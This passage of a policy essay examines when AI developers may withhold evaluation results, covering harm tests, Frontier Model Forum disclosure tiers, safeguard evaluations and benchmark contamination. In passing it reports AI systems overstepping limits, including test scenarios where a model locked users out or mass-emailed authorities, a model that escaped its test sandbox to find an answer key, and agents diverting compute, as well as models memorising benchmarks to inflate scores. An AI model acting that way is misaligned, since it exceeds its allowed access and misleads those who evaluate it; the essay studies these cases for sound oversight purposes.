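| Executive Order 13526 | Lawful ground, if the official can describe damage to national security | Ban on classifying to restrain competition | Explicit ban |
| SB 53 | Lawful ground | Lawful ground for trade secrets | Not a ground |
| RAISE Act | Lawful ground | Lawful ground for trade secrets | Not a ground |
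| EU Code | Lawful ground, if publication would weaken safeguards | Lawful ground for "sensitive commercial information" | Not a ground |

None of the four accepts embarrassment as a reason to withhold information. A company can still do so to avoid embarrassment and give one of the other reasons instead, so it helps to have some way of testing those reasons.

### Four tests and an invented bad result

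Suppose a developer sends 400 dangerous chemistry requests to its new model with all safeguards on. The model answers 60 of them, or 15%. The previous model answered eight, or 2%, and the company published that figure. All 60 requests use the same style of phrasing. Engineers trace the problem to a new training method that makes the model cheaper to run. The draft report also records that managers learned of the result five weeks before launch and kept the date.

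One test is whether the company would withhold the same detail if the result were flattering. This is an inference that doesn't appear in any of the legal texts, though it fits the purpose of the ban on withholding information to prevent embarrassment. A company that published its failure rate when it was 2% needs a good explanation for calling the same statistic too dangerous to publish at 15%.

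A developer could have a safety reason to publish a low failure rate but withhold a high one, since a low rate may deter attackers and a high one may encourage them to keep trying. Treating the two differently is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof of bad faith. But this explanation would be weak for a failure rate of 15%. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.85^10). Anyone whose requests resemble those in the test would find the weakness in an afternoon without reading the report.

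A company can make this test much harder to cheat by deciding which figures it will publish before it runs the evaluation, because then nobody has to guess whether it would have published a better score.

**Can the company name a plausible misuser?** Obama's order requires an official to identify or describe the damage, and the harm test adds a threat model. Requiring both for a particular passage is an inference from the two. The passage on phrasing passes easily, because an amateur who would otherwise have given up could copy the phrasing into the product the same day. The passage about the launch date fails because the minutes of a meeting wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack.

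**Can it publish the embarrassing part without the hazardous part?** This test is based on the separate addendum in Obama's order. The company could report that the model answered 60 of 400 requests, up from eight, and withhold the successful phrasing until it has a fix. Even saying that a single style of phrasing was responsible would give attackers a hint, so a cautious company might also leave that out for a few weeks.

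Some results are both embarrassing to a company and risky to publish. If a downloadable model gave dangerous answers to one very obvious request, almost any honest description of the failure would tell people how to reproduce it. The company would have a good case for delaying publication, preferably until a set date.

**Would only a competitor benefit?** This test, as worded here, is also an inference, and the sources conflict. The American order forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies protect trade secrets. The training method is the hard case. Rivals would like to know how it works, but an attacker without the means to train a large model could do very little with it. The company may be entitled to redact the method, but it should cite trade secrecy as the reason, not public safety.

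The answer to this test is often "no" even when it first looks like "yes". If other developers are about to adopt a similar method, their models may develop the same weakness, which would harm members of the public. The company could warn those developers, without revealing its exact method, that a cost-saving change in training had weakened its model's refusals. Song and colleagues' comparison with aircraft makers applies here.

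On these tests, the company should publish the failure rate and the comparison with the old model. It should withhold the phrasing until there is a fix, and it may keep the details of the training method as a commercial secret. Disclosing the decision to keep the launch date would probably damage its reputation most, but none of the tests justifies hiding it. SB 53 may not oblige the company to publish that decision, since the required summaries cover only assessments, their results and related steps. But if the company leaves it out, it can't honestly cite safety as the reason.

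The tests work only if the person applying them answers honestly, so someone whose launch date could be affected is a poor choice. They are most useful to a reviewer who can see the full document and has no stake in the decision.

### Evidence of commercial withholding

The best-known evidence is an April 2025 *Financial Times* article in which Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. One said the company "cares more about product and less about getting research results out".

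A paper that helps competitors has a commercial cost, while one that makes Gemini look unsafe is embarrassing and might also reduce sales. The former researchers described both concerns as obstacles to publication at the same company, so an outsider who noticed a missing paper couldn't have told which was responsible.

The report is limited evidence because it relies heavily on people who had left, and the embargo covered strategic research in general, not specifically test results or warnings about danger. But it shows that a leading developer was willing to delay publication for competitive reasons. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra only about three weeks before the public launch, so a six-month embargo on a finding from those tests would have continued for months after the release.

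Much safety work at OpenAI also went unpublished, as former employee Calvin French-Owen wrote in his July 2025 essay *Reflections on OpenAI*. This doesn't show that anyone was hiding it. Writing a paper takes weeks, many results are too small to bother with, and researchers under pressure would often rather start the next experiment. These reasons probably account for most unpublished safety research, but a company that has decided to withhold a particular result can also use them as an excuse.

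The evidence from self-driving cars is more direct about motive. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) studied why companies were reluctant to share crash data and found that some treated their safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. A company that has learned from a crash how to prevent another may not want its rivals to learn the same lesson. The incentive is strong because passengers care a great deal about safety.

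The same incentive may not apply to catastrophic risks from AI. A customer who chooses a safer supplier gets only a tiny share of the benefit of making a global disaster slightly less likely, so customers may not pay much for it. That would make research on catastrophic risks less valuable as a trade secret and easier to share. But the same research often also solves problems that matter to customers. An AI agent that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks is a nuisance and an expense to the customer, and it may also be an early sign of something much worse. A developer that learned to prevent this would have a safer product that was also easier to sell.

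Critics of closed-door research say that outside researchers waste time repeating work a company has already done, and that rival developers keep building stronger models without a technique that would have made them safer. Defenders of the practice reply that safety research can speed up AI development generally. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to make models behave as intended. It also helped turn them into popular commercial chatbots, and the revenue paid for more powerful models.

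That example is a problem for a simple rule that companies must publish all their safety research, but it doesn't support a general exemption. The argument concerns techniques that make models more useful, and most bad test results aren't techniques. A developer can describe what went wrong without explaining how to build a better product. Where it can't, for example because the only known fix also improves the model's general abilities, it could tell a small group of other developers first. That group would have to include rivals, which a company with a commercial motive would resist.

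### The argument that disclosure discourages testing

Developers have a better argument for confidentiality than protecting their reputation, which is that they may stop looking for bad results if they must publish them. A company can choose which tests to run and how thorough to make them, so it can avoid embarrassing disclosures by testing less.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. A rigorous test costs $1 million, brings the company $3 million in benefits by helping it find and fix problems, and has a 30% chance of a bad result. An easy test costs the same but brings only $2 million in benefits, with a 5% chance of a bad result. If the results stay private, the rigorous test is worth a net $2 million to the company and the easy one $1 million, so the company runs the rigorous test.

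Now suppose the company must publish, and that a bad result costs it $10 million in lost business. The expected cost of publicity is $3 million for the rigorous test and $0.5 million for the easy one. The rigorous test now loses the company $1 million on average, while the easy one still gains it $0.5 million. The company therefore runs the easy test and publishes a reassuring result, so a rule meant to reveal problems has made them harder to find.

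There is some reason to think that bad press discourages companies from testing their models and publishing the results. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 described test scenarios in which the model locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement about apparent wrongdoing. The press coverage was harsh, and some AI researchers complained that it punished the company for being open. Others thought the criticism was fair because they believed Anthropic wanted this behaviour, though the card called it one of the "concerning extremes". A rival's communications department could easily have concluded that it was safer not to publish such findings, but one episode can't show that anybody tested less.

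If the other figures stay the same, the rigorous test remains the better choice as long as a bad result costs the company less than $4 million. Publication therefore discourages good testing only when the publicity costs more than that, and rules can lower the cost. A company that publishes after fixing the problem can say that it has fixed it, as OpenAI could when SecureBio's account of the weak refusals appeared. Under the European Commission text, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That principle covers reports to the authorities, but a similar one for published test results would remove some of the fear of legal consequences.

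Making publication compulsory rather than voluntary should also help. When only one developer reports an alarming result, its model looks uniquely dangerous. If all of them report the results of similar tests, readers can see that the problem is common, and no company gains an advantage by keeping quiet.

Rules can also limit a company's freedom to avoid testing. Signatories to the EU Code commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results for each new model. A complete absence of testing would therefore be hard to conceal, though an easy test is harder to spot. The law also requires developers to state how far outside evaluators were involved. Those evaluators have less reason to choose an easy test, unless they depend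 on the company for their next contract.

The argument still mostly holds for exploratory tests that no rule requires. A researcher inside a company may get permission to try something unusual only by promising to keep the results private for a while. That bargain can be worth accepting, because otherwise nobody would run the test, but the company should still tell a regulator about any serious danger it finds. It should also say that it is withholding the results because it agreed to the test on condition of confidentiality. If it cites public safety instead, people will be less likely to believe the next company that needs to withhold results for that reason.

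## What to publish from evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Some parts of a report on a dangerous capability evaluation are much riskier to publish than others. An attacker can't use the number of participants, but might need nothing more than the exact wording that got past a model's safeguards. The harm test therefore works best when applied to each part of the report separately.

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model could help people with little training do difficult laboratory work on viruses. The evaluator's report might have these parts:

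| Part | What it gives a reader | What it could give a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Whether the test addresses a danger that matters | Very little, unless it describes an unfamiliar route to harm |
| Method | How hard and how reliable the test was | Little in outline, more if it includes hazardous material |
| Participants | How skilled the people in the comparison were | Perhaps a hint of how much skill the task takes |
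| Model tested | Which product the results apply to | Which model to try |
| Sample tasks | How realistic and difficult the questions were | Hazardous details, if nobody removes them |
| Scores | How capable the model is | Whether the model is worth the effort |
| Threat model | Whether the test fits a believable danger | A plan, if it is specific enough |
| Elicitation | Whether a low score means low ability or a weak attempt | Ways to get better work out of the model |
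| Weaknesses found | What defenders need to fix | A working method of attack |

*Elicitation* is the work testers do to draw out a model's full ability, for instance by giving it software tools, more time or several attempts at each question.

Details that are harmless to publish can change what a score means. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 model and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran it in a harder format that requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had apparently obscured a real improvement. OpenAI wasn't concealing this, since it had disclosed its format and SecureBio recommended the harder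 one only afterwards. But a reader who didn't know about the format would have concluded that the new model was no more capable than the old one.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. One comparison favoured the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Expert scores are among the most useful figures in such a report, and publishing them gives an attacker almost no help.

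How much to publish about elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's abilities, is harder to judge. In an invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra software, more computing time and the best of five attempts. If a score below 60% counted as evidence that the model lacked a dangerous ability, the model would pass or fail depending on how hard the testers tried. Readers need to know about that effort to interpret the score, but a full description of it could also serve as instructions for misuse.

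### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published guidance on reporting biological evaluations that sorts information into three tiers. An asterisk marks information whose right tier may depend on the results.

| Tier | Audience | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods for public benchmarks; participant profile; models tested\*; task examples\*; analysis methodology\*; main high-level findings\*; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
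| 2. Trusted network | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers and outside facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*; elicitation techniques\* |
| 3. Private | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and, where appropriate, a government agency | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

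The training data in the third tier is any data a developer used to make a model better at a biological benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions.

As a precaution, the Forum's default allows wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it is safe, but the public tier is still fairly broad. The Forum wants developers to publish their general risk levels, the performance of human participants, and problems such as bias or too few participants, so a developer that followed this advice would have to publish some unflattering results.

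The tiers are more restrictive for threat models. "Fully specified" ones go only to the trusted network, and those for the most severe threats stay mostly private even within it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks every public report to state the type of attacker, the method of misuse and the AI abilities that would matter. One of its examples describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Such a group would learn nothing from that description, because it already knows these facts about itself. The two sets of guidance are compatible if such a description isn't "fully specified", but the Forum doesn't explain how much detail that term requires.

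Details of a specific weakness start in the private tier. The developer can share them more widely after fixing the weakness or after a preset period, such as 12 months. Until then, the trusted network can learn that some model is exploitable, but not which model or how.

Twelve months would often be too long to wait before publishing. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares developers' safety documents, lists nine from OpenAI between April 2025 and September 2026, about one every two months. With that delay, a weakness could carry over into several new models before outside researchers learned of it. SecureBio waited only about a month before publishing its account of the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra.

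Twelve months could be too short for a weakness in a model that people have already downloaded, because the weakness may be just as useful to an attacker after that. In such cases, a deadline makes sense as a date to review the decision, but not to release the information automatically.

The Frontier Model Forum also reports that many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but there wasn't enough consensus to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests that developers could publish the number of hours spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of software tools, and restrict the rest.

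The number of hours spent on an evaluation is a poor substitute for a description of the work, because an inexperienced team can use 200 hours badly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a better compromise, in which the developer shows the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. Readers still have to rely on trust, but they no longer have to trust only the company whose product is being tested.

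### When disclosure depends on the result

The Frontier Model Forum has a good reason for letting evaluation results affect what is disclosed. A sample question may be harmless to publish if the model answers it badly, but a correct answer could help an attacker. However, readers can learn something from the omission itself.

Suppose a developer tests 100 models and 30 fail. It publishes detailed reports only for models that pass, and it leaves out the details for seven of those 70 because its staff ran out of time. Of the 37 reports without details, 30 are about models that failed, so anyone who knows the pattern can conclude that a model with such a report has an 81% chance of having failed. Attackers can use this to choose which models to try, while customers have to guess what is wrong.

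The developer could hide the 30 failures by withholding the details every time. But it would then give up 63 detailed reports, and outsiders could not check whether the other models had passed.

It is better to say openly that a model failed. If every report gives an overall risk level, leaving out the details reveals nothing more about whether the model passed. The Forum's guidance allows a developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold to publish the risk level and keep most of the potentially harmful information private. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That is about as serious a finding as a developer could report, yet the statement names no pathogen or technique.

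Omissions can still reveal smaller facts. If a developer usually gives separate results for several fields of biology and leaves out virology one year, readers will wonder why. The Forum's notes suggest hiding the specific field when the results make it sensitive, but this works only if the developer doesn't normally name the fields. The developer should therefore choose the headings before testing and use the same ones whatever it finds.

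Some experts want more openness in every category when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability (an "inability" claim). The Forum's reasons are that the details are less hazardous if the model can't do anything dangerous, and that outsiders need them to review the claim.

The need for outside review is the stronger reason. A model may fail a test because the testers wrote poor prompts, gave it too little time or didn't notice that it was refusing to answer. If the developer then wrongly concludes that the model is harmless, it may release the model with light safeguards or let people download it, and it can't take back downloaded copies. Wrongly concluding that a model is dangerous also does harm, especially to biologists whose legitimate questions the filters then block, but the developer can correct that mistake later.

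The argument that the details are less hazardous depends on the developer being right that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If the developer is wrong, its report may describe methods that would bring out that ability with slightly more effort. The developer could avoid most of that risk by publishing the scores, the human comparison and the general method, and giving the full elicitation record to an independent body.

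Readers also need to know what result would have changed the developer's mind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they set those scores before testing. A developer that chooses the pass mark after testing can set it so that almost any score passes.

### Results with and without safeguards

A single score can also mislead if readers don't know which version of the model produced it. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test a version that refuses nothing as well as the version they release. Testing the unrestricted version shows roughly what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. Testing the released version shows whether the safeguards work against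 the attacks testers tried.

A model that lacks dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests is likely to be safe to release, even for download. A model that lacks the abilities but complies with the requests may be safe for now, though its developer needs better safeguards before building a stronger one. A capable model that reliably refuses may be suitable for release on the developer's own servers, with restrictions, but not for download. If a capable model complies, the developer shouldn't release it in any form without stronger safeguards.

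Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. They then turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
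| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 looks as risky as GPT-4o on knowledge alone and as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro on compliance alone, although it scored much higher than Gemini on knowledge. The figures are rough, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six, and Bowen and colleagues don't offer them as definitive safety ratings. They still show that either column could mislead readers by itself.

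Their survey of developers' reports from that period found few that covered both versions. OpenAI's report on o1 did so in detail. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version without explaining how often it refused, and Google reported only on models with safeguards. Meta publicly described its chemical, biological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other versions.

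Bowen and colleagues argue that the released model's refusal rate is useful even if the unrestricted model can't do anything dangerous, because it helps people prepare for the next model, which may be more capable. This is their reply to the objection that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety. They also accept the risk that someone might steal the version without safeguards, and they recommend tight security and restricted access.

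Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always reveal its full ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions two chemical and biological tests on which o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the extra training that stopped it from refusing had also made it less capable. A developer that treats the score without safeguards as the worst case could underestimate the danger.

Publishing the unrestricted score would let attackers see how much they could gain by defeating the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues want the public to know at least whether each version crossed a danger threshold, but they don't insist on exact figures. If the full methods and results are too sensitive to publish, they want a government institute to receive them. The Frontier Model Forum also puts risk levels before and after safeguards in its public tier, so the industry's guidance and its critics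 largely agree on this point.

Companies have since begun to use this distinction in selling their products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available by application to approved organisations. If only a single safety score were published for "the model", customers would be unsure which product it described.

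### What developers publish in practice

Reed and colleagues used the STREAM standard to assess three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A report gets full, partial or no credit on each criterion, based only on the information it contains. The standard measures how well a developer describes its tests, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the description is complete.

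Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were met in full by at least one company, and another eight were met in part. Companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. None of the three companies met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation fully and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusions.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies belong, recommended printing a redacted sample question. The companies' reports came out between April and June, and none of them included one. Anthropic's report mentioned a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge without showing whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning. The companies may have drafted much of their reports before March, but they withheld information that their own industry body considered safe to publish.

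*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, found even less disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to complaints procedures. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. On the questions about risks, the average was 32%. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

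Google wasn't among the four, even though Reed and colleagues had chosen its Gemini report because it was detailed. The index counts only results published at release, which may explain the difference.

The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition changed many questions and made several stricter, and that 55 of the 100 were new. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The scores cover models current in May 2025, so they can't show what companies disclose now.

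Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability scores because the scores help sell models, while risk results may lead to lawsuits. Security is a less convincing explanation for some of the gaps in disclosure. Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding other information, but both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn credit on that question.

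By late 2026 the leading developers' system cards were long and covered many subjects. Free Systems lists 28 cards from nine companies, and the one for GPT-6 Astra runs to about 28,000 words. In its September card, Anthropic reports, with some uncertainty, that its model falls short of a higher danger level, at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

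Critics can use this kind of detail. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for the next versions, Mowshowitz (2026) objects sharply to Anthropic's treatment of one threat model about AI autonomy. Whether or not the objection is right, nobody could have made it if the company had published only a risk level.

Outside evaluators add to what developers publish. SecureBio, for example, published a report on GPT-6.2 Astra but kept the dangerous requests private. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of frontier models still rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, which cover fairness and privacy as well as safety.

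### Would two reviewers make the same decision?

Guidance on disclosure is of limited use if the decision depends on who applies it. The Forum describes its tiers as general recommendations, and they leave a great deal to judgement. For ten of the 18 items, how much to reveal may depend on the results. Eight of these are marked with an asterisk, and the notes add the scientific field and the participants. The Forum doesn't define "high-level" or "in-depth", although those words often determine whether the public sees something.

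The Forum's guidance conflicts when an evaluator finds an unfixed weakness in a publicly available model that could significantly increase biological risk. The passage on models tested recommends naming publicly available models, partly so that outside security experts can help, but the passage on results-dependent information advises against naming a model with this kind of weakness.

More specific standards do better but still require some judgement. Before finalising STREAM, its designers asked five people to score two reports with a draft, then clarified the wording. When Reed and colleagues applied the finished standard, two of the three scored most of the evaluations separately, then all three discussed the results. They settled a few disagreements by majority vote and concluded that some subjective judgement was unavoidable. All three had helped to write the standard, so other scorers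 might well agree less often.

For the transparency index, pairs of scorers made 1,300 decisions independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. If they had awarded points at random, at the same average rate, they would have agreed a little over half the time. But they only had to decide whether a company had disclosed something. Reviewers using the Forum's tiers have the much harder task of predicting what a stranger might do with the information. The Forum's guidance doesn't mention any test of how often these reviewers would agree.

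The Forum consulted experts, but the tiers reflect the preliminary thinking of its member companies, which decide what to publish about their own products. Some of the reasons for secrecy are openly commercial. The second tier covers methods that are "too sensitive" or "proprietary", and the third restricts training data partly because of proprietary concerns. Under these rules, a company could keep a custom-made test from the public without showing that publishing it would help an attacker.

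The tiers still have some value. Developers know more than most people about how attackers misuse their models, and some of the advice goes against their commercial interests. The Forum could fairly easily test how well the tiers work by giving the same draft reports to a reviewer from a member company and one from outside the industry, then publishing how often they chose the same tier. If the company's reviewer usually chose the more secret tier when the two disagreed, outsiders would have good reason to want a say in the next version.

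## Tests and detection rules that lose value when published

Publishing a test question or a detection rule can do harm by making it stop working, whereas a dangerous recipe does harm when somebody follows it. A model trained on the answers, even by accident, can score well without the ability the questions were meant to measure. A filter catches fewer people once they know what it detects.

Publishing a safety test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology exam looks more dangerous than it is. A model trained on a published list of dangerous requests may refuse everything on the list but still answer similar ones, so it looks safer than it is, which is usually the worse mistake.

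### How a published test stops measuring ability

Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. Researchers post questions and answers online for others to use, and people copy them into code repositories, solve them in blog posts and argue about them on forums. A developer then collects a large part of the web as training data. The developer filters out known test questions, but the usual filter looks for matching strings of words and misses reworded questions. The model learns from the questions that remain, so when an evaluator later asks them, its score reflects memory as well as ability.

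Outsiders can rarely see this happen, because most developers keep their training data private. The developers of Olmo 3 published theirs, so Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, could search it. They found exact copies of about half the problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles the developers had used to evaluate the model. They also found equivalents of 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test.

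They then trained the model further on copies of half the questions in a test. On some tests, its score rose by about 20% both on those questions and on the half it hadn't seen, but it rarely improved on related tests. The model had apparently learned to handle that test's style of question, which is more than memorising answers but less than the general skill the test was meant to measure.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a more direct kind of contamination. Its researchers gave four downloadable models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests, with the answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped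 from first to last of the four.

That correction is too harsh. A model that can answer 60% of a 100-question test without memorisation, but has memorised 20 of the questions, scores 68, from the 20 memorised answers and 48 of the other 80. Giving it no credit for the memorised questions lowers its score to 48, which is too low. Counting only the 80 clean questions gives 60% again, provided the leaked ones were typical. But ERNIE had only six clean questions left out of HumanEval's 164, too few for any correction to make the test usable.

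A published answer key can also spoil a test without entering the training data. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes a model that accidentally had internet access and found the key online.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in open-source software. A model reads the report and the existing code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies automatic checks that the model can't see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each problem, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

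OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One was faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 problems, or 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- 35.5% had checks that demanded particular details of implementation, so they rejected fixes that worked.
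- 18.8% had checks for extra functions that the problem never mentioned.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked out because its model had trouble solving them. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. If those can't be solved without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

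The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have given hints, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases. The results show that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how many points each gained from it.

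The two faults made each other worse. When a check requires a name that the problem doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage over one that only writes good code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the software version that had introduced the unmentioned name.

OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. On 8 July, less than five months after making the recommendation, OpenAI withdrew it, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test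 because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Keeping both tests secret from the start would have made them harder to memorise, but it would also have made faults harder to find. The engineers found the faulty checks by reading them, and the three experts who reviewed each problem in 2024 had missed many. Only the owner of a private test could have noticed such faults, which could have distorted scores for years.

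### Held-out questions, canary strings and retired tests

Evaluators usually compromise by publishing their method, and perhaps some sample questions, while keeping a held-out set of questions private. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. *NitiBench+* (2026), which covers Thai law, has a private test of 500 questions and a reserve of 672 to replace it if it leaks. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which researchers wrote a private test closely matching a public arithmetic test. Several families of models did up to 13% worse on the private version.

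Other comparisons found smaller gaps. In *GIM* (2026), 47 model configurations got almost the same results on public and private questions, and models did slightly worse on AusClinBench's public questions. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, the difference ranged from 0.8 points in favour of the private half to 9.6 points in favour of the public half. *MCP-Atlas* treats a large gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination, because one half may just be easier. An evaluator can allow for a difference in difficulty by first measuring the gap on models trained before the questions came out. If those models show a gap of two points and a new one shows nine, the evaluator only has to explain the extra seven.

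Even this method would miss some contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on some of a test's questions also raised scores on its unseen questions, so the public and private scores could rise together. The safest check is a new test of the same ability, written by someone else.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which the best models' scores are too close together to rank them. Private tests saturated about as much as public ones, while older and smaller tests tended to saturate more. The study is good evidence that secret tests still saturate, but much weaker evidence about whether secrecy prevents cheating, because only four of the 60 tests were private and a test can also saturate when models have really mastered the task.

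Secrecy may also change what developers work on. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI companies, customers and evaluators. In the simulation, private tests narrowed the gap between a model's score and its customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to test against real markets.

Adding a canary string is a protection that takes much less effort. Researchers put this unique run of characters in test files, and in articles discussing them, so that developers can filter those documents out of training data. The designers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, introduced the idea in 2022. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included a marked document. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on LessWrong, at least five leading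 models have done so, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This doesn't prove that a model trained on the test questions, because the marked document may have been an article about the test.

Google filters out the text of known test questions instead of looking for canary strings. The post calls this the weaker method because it can miss discussions of the answers and tests Google hasn't thought of. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that it is the stronger one because it also catches copies that nobody marked. Both points seem right, and a developer could easily use both filters. Neither will stop a developer that wants an inflated score. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that canary strings work only if developers know about them and choose to act on them.

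Private test questions also leak when they are used. An evaluator who runs them on a developer's servers sends them to the developer and must rely on a promise not to keep them. Held-out sets should therefore not be used indefinitely, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a test. After retiring a test, the evaluator can publish it in full so that outsiders can check the old scores, unless the questions are themselves hazardous.

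Until then, outsiders have to take much on trust. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) objects that closed tests make it harder to see why a score changed, and that companies can still practise in private and report only their best results. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, reduces the first problem by attaching a hash to each item. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator who publishes the hashes in advance can later prove that the questions stayed the same, but this doesn't show that the questions were good.

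### Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply to a detector?

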